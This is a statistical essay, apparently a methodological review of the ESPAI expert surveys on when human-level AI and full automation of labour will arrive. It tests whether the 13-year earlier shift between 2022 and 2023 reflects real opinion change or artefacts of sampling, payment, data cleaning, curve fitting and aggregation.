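Paying people may change who replies as well as how many. A researcher with no interest in the future of AI has little reason to spend 15 minutes on a survey for free, but might do it for $50. If people replied out of interest in 2022 and many replied for the money in 2023, the later sample would contain more people who had never thought much about the subject, and the answers could shift even if no one had changed their mind.

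The pilot could be used to test this, because the organisers assigned payment at random. Someone could compare the two groups' forecasts, using only replies sent before everyone was offered payment. But each group probably gave at most a hundred answers on HLMI, so only a large difference would be detectable.

### Two venues or six

The most visible change in the series is the move from two venues to six, and the 2023 wave allows a direct check of its effect. About 58% of the people who opened that survey had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original venues. Grace and colleagues compared this group's forecasts with everyone else's, and the dates differed by about 0.25 years for HLMI and about 6.3 years for FAOL. Of the 38 forecasts they compared, 35 differed by less than seven months.

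The effect on the combined forecast is smaller than these gaps, because authors from the new venues make up only 42% of the sample. Including them would move the HLMI date by about a tenth of a year, and would account for less than three years of the reported 48-year shift in the FAOL date. They would have to expect HLMI about 30 years sooner than authors from the old venues to have produced its whole 13-year shift.

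The check is a little weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the paper describes the comparison in one place as old venues against new and in another as old venues against the full sample. If the second description is right, the gap between old and new venues is more than twice the reported one, though still under a year for HLMI. Second, with roughly 1,000 answers on HLMI from one group and 700 from the other, sampling error could easily move the gap by two or three years, though that is still far too little to matter for a 13-year shift.

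This settles whether adding venues in 2023 changed the result. It can't settle whether the NeurIPS and ICML authors of 2022 were the same kind of people as those of 2021, let alone those of 2015. The first two waves drew on the same two conferences, but the pool of authors grew about fivefold between them. (Surveys by other teams draw on different populations again.)

There is no sign that newcomers and veterans have different timelines, which matters because rapid growth tends to bring in people at the start of their careers. In 2023, neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts. Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2016 wave also found that neither seniority nor citations predicted them.

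The respondents' level of experience also changed little. Their median career length was six years in 2016, and the 2023 respondents had worked in their area for a median of five years.

This evidence is reassuring but limited. The 2023 analysis of time in the field divided about 200 people into four groups, the smallest with 36 members, so it could have missed a difference of several years between groups. Newcomers may also differ from their predecessors in ways unrelated to experience, such as the topics they work on.

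### What a change of region could do

The trait most clearly linked to timelines is where respondents took their first degree. In all three waves, those who studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who studied in North America. In 2023, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the other respondents as a group.

Suppose nobody changes their mind and only the mix of respondents changes. The forecast then moves by roughly this amount:

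*change in forecast ≈ change in the group's share × gap between the groups*

Given the 11-year gap, a change in the mix of respondents could move the forecast at most 11 years earlier, and only if the share of Asian graduates rose from zero to 100%. Even that implausible change falls short of the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. A rise of 20 percentage points, which would still be remarkable in fourteen months, would account for about two years. This calculation uses the 2023 gap for both surveys, so a change in mix could have had a somewhat larger effect if regional views were further apart in 2022.

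The mix of respondents could matter much more when they are grouped by where they graduated, because in 2016 the forecasts of Asian and North American graduates differed by 44 years (30 against 74). If Asian graduates had replaced North American ones in 30% of the sample, the forecast would have moved about 13 years earlier (0.30 × 44 = 13.2) without anyone changing their opinion. This figure is approximate because the analysts average curves, not dates, but such a change in the mix could create or hide a shift as large as the famous one.

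The actual change in regional mix was much smaller. Among 2016 respondents with a known region, about 33% had studied in Asia and 28% in North America. Among those who answered the HLMI question in 2023 and gave a region, the shares were 39% and 26%. If the whole increase in the Asian share had been matched by a fall in the North American share, and the two groups' forecasts had differed as much as they did in 2016, the overall forecast would have moved two or three years earlier over the seven years. That is larger than the one-year shift reported between 2016 and 2022, so a comparison of those two surveys has to take region into account.

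The 44-year gap in 2016 is between Asia and North America alone, while the 11-year gap in 2023 is between Asia and all other regions, including Europe. In a regression on the 2016 answers, North Americans predicted a wait for HLMI nearly three times as long as Asians did, and Europeans predicted one about 1.7 times as long. Adding Europeans to the comparison group would therefore have narrowed the 2016 gap too. Views may have converged across regions, but the difference between the two gaps doesn't measure by how much.

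### Separating changes of view from changes of mix

The same reasoning works when views and mix both change. For any set of groups, the change in an overall average has two parts:

*change = Σ (group's average share × change in its view) + Σ (group's average view × change in its share)*

Each "average" is the mean of the two waves. The first sum is the change within groups, and the second is the composition effect.

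In an invented example, respondents in two survey waves estimate the probability of HLMI by 2050. In the first wave, Asian graduates are 30% of respondents and give 60%, while the others give 40%, so the overall figure is 46%. In the second wave, Asian graduates are 50% of respondents and give 64%, while the others give 46%, so the overall figure is 55%.

The average rose by nine percentage points. Changes within the groups account for 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2 points of this, and the change in the mix of respondents accounts for the other 62 × 0.2 − 43 × 0.2 = 3.8 points. Both groups raised their probabilities, but by less than nine points.

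This split works better with probabilities than with dates. The aggregate forecast for any future year is a plain average of everyone's curves, so the two parts add up exactly. The date on which the averaged curve crosses 50% can't be split as exactly.

The method separates only the traits that the analysts include. If Asian graduates in the second wave are more likely to work in industry than those in the first, and people in industry have different timelines, the difference will look like a change of view among Asian graduates. Asking the same people again avoids the problem, as *Forecasting AI Progress* did with its 49 matched respondents.

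Weighting uses the same information to adjust the average itself. Each respondent counts for more or less than one person, depending on how well the sample represents their group:

*weight = group's share of the target population ÷ group's share of respondents*

Grace and colleagues weight every respondent equally, but they found that people in Asia were 84% as likely to reply in 2023 as the average person contacted. To correct for this, each Asian respondent should count as about 1.19 people (1 ÷ 0.84). That would raise the Asian share of the HLMI answers from 39% to about 46%. With a gap of 11 years between the forecasts of Asian respondents and the rest, the overall forecast would move earlier by less than a year.

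Analysts also have to decide what the weights should match. They can estimate what the field thought at the time by weighting each wave to match the people contacted that year. To learn whether researchers have been persuaded of something, they need to weight both waves to the same fixed mix of groups, which estimates how far views changed within those groups. The two results will differ if the mix of groups in the field is changing.

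Weighting can't correct for everything. It uses the Asian graduates who replied to represent those who didn't, which works only if the two groups hold similar views. It also makes the result noisier when a few people have large weights.

### Who stays away

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who responded to the 2023 survey invitation and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate.

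A low response rate in one group biases the result only if that group also thinks differently. Most of these traits had no significant link to answers about HLMI. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of either sample. Region matters more because it affects both who replies and what they forecast. AI Impacts points out in its FAQ that this bias makes the published dates too late, because people with shorter timelines reply less.

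Comparisons over time depend on whether the same kinds of people fail to respond in each wave. The 2016 paper similarly compares 406 respondents (more than the 352 it reports elsewhere) with 399 nonrespondents. Women made up 5.4% of the respondents and 10.0% of the nonrespondents. The nonrespondents had more citations and had been in the field longer, an average of 11.1 years compared with 8.6 for the respondents. Asian graduates were slightly less common among the respondents, but that difference could be due to chance. The pattern was much the same in 2023.

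Respondents' interest in the subject was also stable. In 2016, 8% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, compared with 7.6% in 2023. That share should have risen if enthusiasts had become a larger part of the sample.

Grace and colleagues describe no such audit for the 2022 wave, which is the starting point for the 13-year shift. Bias that looks similar in 2016 and 2023 was probably similar in 2022, but that wave also had no mention of payment and far more dropouts.

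An audit like this is also limited to facts that are easy to look up, which don't include a researcher's probability of HLMI by 2043. The organisers try to keep opinions from influencing who takes part by describing the topic vaguely, in 2023 as "the future of AI progress". This has become harder as the survey has become better known. The 2023 invitation linked to earlier waves, and by then the press had covered the results and many researchers had taken part before.

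AI Impacts thinks AI safety researchers are probably more likely to reply, and a few people have written to make sure that like-minded colleagues got an invitation. In 2024 the organisers gave people a link for explaining why they were declining, and two of the twelve who used it objected to consequences they expected from such research. Twelve replies out of tens of thousands of invitations are too few to estimate how common such objections are.

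The organisers already have a better source in their own data. In 2022 only 8% or 9% of people had replied before the reminders began, so about half of the eventual respondents replied only after at least one reminder. Without the reminders, these late repliers would have counted as nonrespondents. If their forecasts match those of the early repliers, that is some evidence that the people who never replied aren't very different either. It isn't proof, because people who ignore every reminder may differ from those who eventually reply.

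### The worst case

We can work out how wrong the results could be without assuming anything about the people who didn't reply. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction. The response rate was 15%, so these respondents were 5.7% of everyone contacted (0.15 × 0.38). The true share of everyone contacted who hold this view could be anywhere from 5.7%, if no nonrespondents share it, to 90.7%, if all of the remaining 85% do.

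The width of this range is the proportion of people who didn't reply, so contacting more people would still leave it at 85 percentage points if the response rate stayed the same. The bounds are even less useful for the median date of HLMI. Because more than half of the people didn't reply, their answers could put the median anywhere from next year to never.

Comparing two waves increases the uncertainty. In 2022 the response rate was 17% and 48% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the share among everyone contacted could have been anywhere from 8.2% to 91.2%. The share fell by ten points among respondents, but among everyone contacted it could have fallen by as much as 85 points or risen by as much as 83.

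Either extreme is implausible because it would require nearly all nonrespondents to disagree with most respondents. The bounds are still useful because they show how much any conclusion depends on assumptions about nonrespondents. But someone who relied on the bounds alone could learn nothing from almost any voluntary survey.

The method is more useful when few answers are missing. AI Impacts applies it to the small number of people who dropped out of the 2023 survey or skipped a question on extinction. Even if all of them had been among the least worried, the median probability of extinction or a similar outcome would still have been 5%.

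The 2022 wave doesn't pass the same test so easily. About 24% of its respondents gave no answer on the impact of HLMI. If they had all given the lowest probabilities of an extremely bad outcome, the median for the whole group would have been at about the 34th percentile of the answers actually given. A quarter of those answers were 0%, so the true median could have been below the published 5%.

### Stable bias is enough

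A constant nonresponse bias cancels out when waves are compared, so what matters is how far the bias would have to change to produce a false shift. Write *r* for the response rate and *D* for the gap between the average respondent's forecast and the average nonrespondent's. The respondents' average then differs from the average of everyone contacted by (1 − *r*)*D*. When someone subtracts one wave from the next, the error in the difference is:

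(1 − *r*₂)*D*₂ − (1 − *r*₁)*D*₁

If respondents expected HLMI 20 years sooner than nonrespondents in both 2022 and 2023, the published dates would be about 17 years too early in each wave. The error in the change between the waves would be only 0.4 years, and it would come entirely from the drop in the response rate from 17% to 15%.

The gap between respondents and nonrespondents would have to change by about 15 years to create a false 13-year shift. For example, the two groups might have agreed in 2022, but by 2023 respondents expected HLMI 15 years sooner than nonrespondents. That is hard to believe, because the difference would be larger than the one between Asian graduates and everyone else, and it would have had to appear within fourteen months.

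It is easier to imagine that a change in who replied moved the forecast by a few years. In 2023 the organisers offered payment, far more people finished the survey, and AI had been in the news all year. Any of these could have changed who took part, although it isn't clear whether they would make the forecast earlier or later.

Results about risk are more sensitive to who replies. The share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell by ten percentage points. A change of about 12 points in the gap between respondents and nonrespondents would be enough to produce that whole fall. Payment might have had an effect that large if it brought in many people who had never worried about AI.

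The organisers could measure the gap instead of making assumptions about it. AI Impacts suggests in its FAQ that it could pay some people much more than $50 and estimate the effect. If they chose 1,000 people at random and two-thirds replied, the worst-case range would shrink from 85 points to 33. Comparing this group with the ordinary respondents would also show roughly how unusual the people who normally reply are. At $200 each, the payments would cost about $133,000, slightly less than the total for paying $50 to each of the 2,778 people who replied in 2023. Nobody knows whether $200 would be enough to get that many replies.

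## How much of a change can data cleaning and analysis produce?

Even if the right people had replied to every wave, analysts would still have to turn their answers into a date. They discard answers that make no sense, put the rest into a common form, then fit curves and average them. Each step involves a choice, and making the same choices in every wave doesn't always cancel their effect. In one case below, a choice that stayed the same throughout determines whether a forecast appears to have moved earlier or later.

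### Which answers the analysts throw out

The three probabilities in an answer shouldn't fall over time, because anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043, but some respondents gave falling ones. Someone who answers 50%, 30% and 20% for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead has probably divided 100% among three periods instead of giving running totals.

The analysts drop these answers. If the same person also gave a possible answer that added up to exactly 100%, they drop that too, since it suggests the same misunderstanding. Grace and colleagues list the exclusions for all the timing questions together, including those on jobs and narrow tasks.

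| Reason for dropping an answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fall over time | 92 | 555 |
| Probabilities add up to 100%, from someone who gave falling ones elsewhere | 27 | 117 |
| No numerical probability | 6 | 21 |
| No numerical year | 15 | 95 |
| Incomplete | 79 | 568 |
| **Total dropped** | **219 of 5,218 (4.2%)** | **1,356 of 17,793 (7.6%)** |

The share of dropped answers nearly doubled, although the rules in the table stayed the same. Some people who took part for the $50 in 2023 may have rushed through the questions, but nobody has tested this.

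The discarded answers would have to be unusual to move the headline date much. If the missing 7.6% had all given HLMI no chance by 2047, restoring them would lower the average for that year from 50% to about 46%. The averaged curve rises by roughly one percentage point a year around 2047, so the date would move about four years later. The real effect is probably far smaller, because people who misread a question are unlikely to all be extreme sceptics.

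The rule about totals of 100% also misses some people. A respondent who answers 20%, 30% and 50%, and never gives falling probabilities, stays in the data. If they meant the probabilities for three separate periods, their running totals should have been 20%, 50% and 100%, so the analysts treat them as more sceptical than they are. This mistake is possible only in the fixed-years format and could explain a small part of why that format produces later dates.

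The paper gives inconsistent counts of the people affected by the 2023 exclusions. In one passage, 206 people gave falling probabilities and 67 had answers excluded because they added up to 100%. In another, the counts are 196 and 7. For the second group, 67 is more plausible than 7, because seven people would have had to give about 17 such answers each, and the average respondent answered fewer than seven timing questions.

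There is no equivalent list for 2016. The published counts for that wave are from before cleaning, so they don't show what share the analysts dropped.

### The year 2033, and "never"

Some respondents typed a calendar year, such as "2033", instead of a number of years, in this case 10. Without correction, that answer would count as a forecast of more than two thousand years. In both 2022 and 2023, the analysts assumed that any number between 2000 and 3000 was a calendar year and subtracted the year of the survey. They also changed answers such as "<20" to 20.

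An answer of "never" is harder to convert to a number of years, and the rule for doing so changed. In 2022 the analysts replaced "never" with the largest number of years that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 they replaced it with 100,000,000 years. Grace and colleagues report that their analysis was not sensitive to the value they chose.

This is expected because the analysts average probabilities, not years. Someone who puts the 50% point 10,000 years away and someone who puts it 100 million years away both give HLMI almost no chance by 2047, so they lower the average for 2047 by about the same amount.

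If the analysts had averaged years instead, their rule for handling "never" answers would have determined the result. In the 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median time until a 90% chance of HLMI is 50 years and the mean is about 457,000 years. Four "never" answers among the 875 people in the fixed-probabilities half would be enough to produce that mean.

### A curve that can't pass through all three points

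A gamma curve has only a shape and a scale to adjust, so it can match any two of a respondent's points but usually not the third. Not every respondent is as easy to fit as the imaginary one from earlier.

A respondent might give a 10% chance of HLMI within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 150. They think it will probably come soon, but if it doesn't, it could take a very long time. The best-fitting gamma curve passes through the first two points but reaches practically 100% well before year 150, so it almost eliminates the 10% chance the respondent gave to a wait of more than 150 years.

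This happens because the analysts judge the fit by squared gaps in probability. If a curve gives 100% where the respondent said 90%, the penalty is only 0.1² = 0.01, and it can't grow no matter how far off the date is. The penalty for missing the 50% point can reach 0.25. The curve with the smallest total penalty therefore often fits poorly at one end.

Adamczewski found this pattern in the real data. The typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% of fits were extremely poor. In the examples he shows, the worst-fitting point was always the 10% or 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave more than 99.9%, multiplying the odds by 777.

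He tried two repairs. The first was to keep the gamma curve but measure the fit by log loss:

−Σ [*p* log *F* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *F*)]

Here *p* is the respondent's probability for a date and *F* is the curve's. As *F* approaches 100%, the last term grows without limit unless the respondent was also certain, so a curve that doesn't reflect their doubts now counts as a poor fit. The second fix replaced the gamma with a flexible curve that passes exactly through all three points. He also tried other standard families, such as the Weibull distribution.

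None of this made much difference to the combined forecast. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why, though he suggests the many acceptable fits outweigh the bad ones. It probably also helps that the errors are concentrated at the ends of each person's curve, while the headline date depends mostly on the middle.

### Mean or median?

How the analysts combine the curves matters more. Suppose three people give HLMI a 10%, 20% and 90% chance of arriving by a certain date. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%. If the third person changes their answer from 90% to 60%, the mean falls to 30% and the median stays at 20%.

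For a later date, the same three people might give 30%, 85% and 99%. The mean is then 71% and the median is 85%, because the remaining sceptic's answer lowers the mean. The median starts below the mean and ends above it, so using the median makes the group look more certain about when the event will happen. Adamczewski found this for HLMI, FAOL and all four named jobs.

ESPAI's analysts have always used the mean. Adamczewski uses the median, but he rates his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low". He chose it for convenience, because taking the median of everyone's probabilities for a given year produces the same curve as taking the median of everyone's years for a given probability, which isn't true of the mean.

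He considered a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If two people give probabilities of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But this method fails if anyone's probability is exactly zero, because the combined forecast then becomes zero too, and many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in any given year.

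Capping extreme answers could make the method usable. When Adamczewski limited all answers to between roughly 10% and 90%, the result resembled the ordinary mean. The ordinary mean is therefore close to what the method would give if nobody had been more confident than that. He considers these caps too severe because the questionnaire itself asks people for their 10% and 90% points.

### The choice can reverse a trend

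The choice of method can still affect the measured change when every wave uses the same one. The next table compares 2016 with 2023 in two ways. The "averaged curves" rows give the dates that Grace and colleagues publish. The "median answer" rows use no fitted curves. They add the median number of years given in the fixed-probabilities half to the year of the survey. AI Impacts reports these medians for 2016, and Adamczewski reports them for 2023.

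| Forecast | Method | 2016 | 2023 | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | Averaged curves | 2025 | 2027 | 2 years later |
| 10% chance of HLMI | Median answer | 2031 | 2028 | 3 years earlier |
| 50% chance of HLMI | Averaged curves | 2061 | 2047 | 14 years earlier |
| 50% chance of HLMI | Median answer | 2056 | 2043 | 13 years earlier |
| 10% chance of FAOL | Averaged curves | 2036 | 2037 | 1 year later |
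| 10% chance of FAOL | Median answer | 2066 | 2063 | 3 years earlier |
| 50% chance of FAOL | Averaged curves | 2138 | 2116 | 22 years earlier |
| 50% chance of FAOL | Median answer | 2106 | 2093 | 13 years earlier |

The 50% date for HLMI moved earlier by almost the same amount under both methods, so neither the gamma curve nor the averaging caused that shift. The 50% date for FAOL also moved earlier under both methods, but by quite different amounts.

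The 10% dates moved in opposite directions. The question format can't explain the shift for HLMI, because the answers from the half of respondents who were asked about fixed years agree with the medians in the table. In 2016, the median respondent in that half gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 20 years, or by 2036. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance within 10 years, or by 2033.

A more likely reason is that a small minority can bring the averaged curve to 10%. If one respondent in ten is nearly certain that HLMI will arrive by some date and everyone else gives it no chance, the average is about 10%. In 2016 the averaged curve reached 10% only nine years ahead, and seven of those years had passed by the 2023 wave, so that date could not move much earlier. The median respondent's 10% date was further off and could move more.

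I wouldn't read much into the exact figure of three years. People like to answer in round numbers such as 5, 10 and 15, so the median tends to move in jumps. But whether one concluded that researchers had become more or less worried about HLMI arriving very soon would depend on which of these methods one used.

### Adamczewski's single forecast

Adamczewski's other large change was to pool the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions. He regards the questions as two ways of asking the same thing, and thinks publishing the results separately lets readers pick whichever date suits them. More people answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers until both counted equally.

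| Version of the 2023 forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling HLMI and FAOL explains most of the change from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski applied the median and the flexible curves to HLMI and FAOL separately, the 50% dates were very similar to the published ones.

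Using the median mainly affects the later years of the forecast. With the median, the pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the separate forecasts, even though half of its answers are about FAOL. With the mean, the FAOL forecast doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of respondents still give it a low probability centuries from now. Those respondents have little effect on the median once they are clearly outnumbered.

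His preferred summary is that the median expert gives a 20% chance of all tasks or occupations being automatable by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. He would rather people quote these two dates than a single date for a 50% chance, since they at least show that the forecast is uncertain. He also wants charts to show how much researchers disagree. The middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

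Quoting two dates and showing the disagreement both seem like clear improvements. Pooling is harder to judge, and Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in it. If respondents understood "every task" and "every occupation" as different things, the pooled date mixes forecasts of two different events and isn't a forecast of either.

A more practical problem for comparisons over time is that he reanalysed only the 2023 wave. Comparing his date of 2073 with the published date of 2060 for the 2022 wave would suggest that the expected date had moved 13 years later, whereas the published dates for the two waves show it moving 13 years earlier.

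### When one wave has two dates

Even without a reanalysis, the same wave sometimes appears in the literature with more than one date.

| Forecast for a 50% chance | Dates in print | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 wave | 2061 and 2057 | The first comes from the averaged curves, the second from the median answer in one format |
| FAOL, 2016 wave | 2138 and 2136 | Probably 122 years, and the same figure rounded to 120 |
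| HLMI, 2022 wave | 2059 and 2060 | Unclear |
| FAOL, 2023 wave | 2116 and 2110 | Unclear |

The figure 2057 appears in Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2016 wave, where they compare their result with another team's median. AI Impacts explains that it is the median answer from the fixed-probabilities half. However, that median was 40 years, and 40 years from 2016 is 2056, so a one-year difference remains unexplained. Someone who measured from 2057 to 2047 would find a ten-year shift between 2016 and 2023 instead of fourteen.

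The later paper by Grace and colleagues gives both dates for FAOL from the 2016 survey, one in the text and the other in a table. The original paper has the same discrepancy, with 120 years in its abstract and 122 in the body.

Rounding doesn't explain the 2022 discrepancy as easily. AI Impacts first reported a figure of 36.6 years, which gives early 2059 when counted from the last day of the survey, 3 August 2022. The later paper gives 37 years but a date of 2060, which would fit a count from 2023. The analysts may also have recalculated the result under slightly different rules. If the 2022 date were 2059, the well-known 13-year shift would be 12 years.

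The 2110 comes from Adamczewski's table, where he labels it as the result of the earlier method. His HLMI date under that method matches the published 2047, so it is odd that his FAOL date is six years off the published one. But the FAOL curve is very flat at that point, and a difference of a percentage point or two in the average could move the date by six years. For the same reason, a change of a few years in any FAOL date means little.

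One problem is that the original calculations were hard to repeat. According to Adamczewski, the earlier analyses relied on notebooks whose code someone had to run by hand in a particular, undocumented order.

### What a before-and-after test looks like

In a 2026 survey about AI and the American economy, the organisers published their results before and after each adjustment, so readers can measure the effect of processing directly. The respondents included economists, AI specialists, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). They forecast measures such as economic growth, overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

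The first adjustment was to check for inconsistent answers. For example, a person's overall growth forecast should lie within the range of their forecasts for the three scenarios. The organisers wrote to people whose answers failed a check and let them revise. If an overall forecast still lay outside the range, they dropped that person's answers on the topic.

The checks reduced the number of members of the public in the chart of growth forecasts from 401 to 261. Yet the public's median forecast for growth around 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, fell only from 5% to 4.5%. The economists' forecast for 2030 in the same scenario fell from 3.5% to 3.3%.

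The second adjustment weighted the economists' answers to match the makeup of the group invited. Economists with more than 20 years' experience made up 57% of those invited but only 26% of those who took part, and North Americans were underrepresented too. Under the rapid progress scenario, weighting lowered the economists' 2050 forecasts from 4.0% to 3.5% for growth and from 58% to 55% for the share of adults working or looking for work.

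As the organisers point out, these changes are small compared with the forecasters' own uncertainty, but they can be large compared with the differences between forecasts. Overall, the economists expected growth of 2.5% in 2050. Rapid AI progress seemed to add 1.5 percentage points to that before weighting and 1.0 after, so weighting removed a third of the estimated effect.

A comparison between waves has the same weakness because it also measures the difference between two uncertain forecasts. The useful test is to compare the size of an adjustment with the size of the shift that people want to explain.

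### One procedure for every wave

The remedy is to process the raw answers from every wave in the same way, with the same rules for dropping answers, the same value for "never", the same starting date for counting years, and the same method of fitting and averaging. The written procedure should be detailed enough for a stranger to get the same dates from the same data.

Using one consistent procedure would remove differences like the one between 2059 and 2060, but it wouldn't show whether a trend depends on the procedure. To find that out, analysts need to repeat the comparison under several reasonable methods: mean and median, gamma and flexible curves, strict and lenient cleaning, each question format separately, and HLMI and FAOL both apart and pooled. If a shift keeps its direction and rough size under all of them, processing probably didn't cause it. In the limited check above, the shift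 to an earlier 50% date for HLMI between 2016 and 2023 passes this test, but the shift to a later 10% date fails.

Most of what this requires already exists. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers from 2022 and 2023. It must still have had the individual answers from 2016 when it wrote up the 2022 wave, because it plotted the curves fitted to them. AI Impacts announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that Adamczewski's code is open for anyone to use. The flexible curves depend on a paid service, but they hardly change the result, so an analyst without access could use gamma curves fitted by log loss.

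AI Impacts plans to use the new code for future waves. If it publishes the 2024 results as a pooled median, the comparable 2023 figure will be 2073, not 2047. There will be no comparable published figure for 2016 or 2022 until someone runs those waves through the same code.

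## Did the expected date of human-level AI move thirteen years between 2022 and 2023?

For now, comparing all three waves requires using dates from the older procedure. Grace and colleagues list four such dates for each wave.

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Change, 2016 to 2022 | Change, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 | 4 years later | 2 years earlier |
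| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 1 year earlier | 13 years earlier |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 | 14 years later | 13 years earlier |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 26 years later | 48 years earlier |

All four dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but three of them had moved later between 2016 and 2022, so the two periods need to be judged separately.

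### Comparing the middle of the answers

Only 461 people gave a usable answer on HLMI in 2022, so some of the 13-year shift could be chance. Comparing averages can't show how much, because a single "never" would outweigh hundreds of typical answers.

Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means. A trimmed mean is the average of the answers that remain after the analyst drops a fixed share from each end, commonly 20%. Suppose ten people say that the chance of HLMI will reach 50% in 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 50, 100 and 100,000,000 years. The ordinary mean is about ten million years. The 20% trimmed mean, which leaves out the two lowest and two highest answers, is 25 years.

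The test divides the difference between the two trimmed means by its standard error:

*T* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*d*₁ + *d*₂), where *d* = (*n* − 1)*s*² / [*h*(*h* − 1)]

For each wave, *m* is the trimmed mean, *n* is the number of answers and *h* is the number left after trimming. To calculate the variance *s*², the analyst replaces each trimmed answer with the nearest remaining one, because leaving the trimmed answers out would understate the spread. Grace and colleagues used a bootstrap version, which draws many random resamples from the data to estimate how large *T* gets by chance.

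For HLMI, *T* was 4.96 and *p* was .0001. The next table gives the results for HLMI, FAOL and the questions about jobs. Positive numbers mean that respondents in 2023 expected the event in fewer years than respondents in 2022 did.

| Time until a 50% chance of automation | Fall in the trimmed mean (years) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
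| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| A job the respondent thought would be among the last | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

The organisers randomly assigned the HLMI question and the job questions to different people, and the shift appeared in both groups. The same people answered all three questions with the largest falls, so those falls are not three separate confirmations.

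The interval for FAOL is about five times as wide as the one for HLMI. Fewer people answered the FAOL question, and they disagreed more. In the 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the middle 70% of respondents put the 50% point for FAOL 20 to 200 years away, compared with 7 to 50 years for HLMI. The test supports a shift towards earlier dates for FAOL, but the estimate of 48 years for its size is very uncertain.

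All of these results come from the fixed-probabilities half. The other respondents never named a year, so there were no years to trim. Any evidence that their forecasts shifted must come from other results.

### How much of the fall is the passage of time?

If Yuen's test compared years ahead instead of calendar dates, it counted the time between the two surveys as part of the fall.

The test almost certainly compared the number of years until HLMI, not calendar dates. Grace and colleagues describe it as a test of the "predicted time until a 50% chance of HLMI", and the question asked for a number of years.

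The two surveys were about fourteen months apart, so 1.2 years should be subtracted from each difference. That leaves 11.3 years for HLMI, with an interval from 6.4 to 16.2, and 36.3 years for FAOL, with an interval from 11.9 to 60.8. Both intervals are well above zero, so the correction matters little here, though it would matter more if the surveys were six years apart.

The 11.3-year figure is the change in the typical answer from one half of the respondents, while the published 13-year figure is the change in the date at which the average of all respondents' curves crosses 50%. It is reassuring that the two calculations give similar results.

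### Each format against itself

Grace and colleagues give another argument that the shift is real. The fixed-years format always produces later forecasts, and in 2023 it put HLMI 34 years away. That is still sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, which includes answers from the format that produces earlier dates. They call this "a substantial shift of predictions closer to the present".

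The comparison is less impressive in calendar dates, because the 2023 fixed-years forecast is 2057, only two or three years before the combined 2022 forecast. Sampling error alone could produce a gap of that size.

The comparison is also mismatched, because it compares a forecast from one question format with a forecast that combines two. In 2022 the fixed-years forecast was about nine years later than the combined one. If that format had still added nine years in 2023, its forecast of 34 years would correspond to a combined forecast of about 25. The argument therefore understates the shift it is meant to support.

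Comparing each format with itself is fairer. The preliminary figures that Katja Grace gave for the 2022 wave make this possible.

| Format | 2022 forecast | 2023 forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 29 years, or 2051 | 17 years, or 2040 | 11 years earlier |
| Fixed years | 46 years, or 2068 | 34 years, or 2057 | 11 years earlier |

Answers moved by the same amount in both question formats, which partly makes up for the lack of a significance test on the fixed-years format. The split of respondents between the formats also didn't change enough to matter. In 2023, 875 people answered the HLMI question in one format and 837 in the other.

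The expected date moved 11 years in each question format but 13 years when the formats were combined, probably because the 2022 figures for the separate formats are preliminary. They predate the "small code changes and improvements to data cleaning" that, according to a footnote in Grace and colleagues' preprint, moved the combined 2022 date from 2059 to 2060. Rounding could account for the rest of the difference.

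### What else could have moved the date?

If researchers hadn't changed their minds, something else would have to explain the 13 years.

- **Venues:** adding four venues in 2023 moved the date by about a tenth of a year.
- **Regional mix:** a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of Asian graduates, which is hard to imagine in fourteen months, would account for about two years.
- **Processing:** the 2060 and the 2047 come from nearly the same code, but the analysts dropped a larger share of answers in 2023, which could account for up to four years in an extreme case.
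- **Wording:** the HLMI question kept its wording, so only changes to the order of the questions could have had an effect, and nobody has measured that.

If the first three factors all had their largest possible effect, and all in the same direction, they would explain about six of the thirteen years. The other seven would have to come from question order, chance, a change in who replied, or a real change in experts' views.

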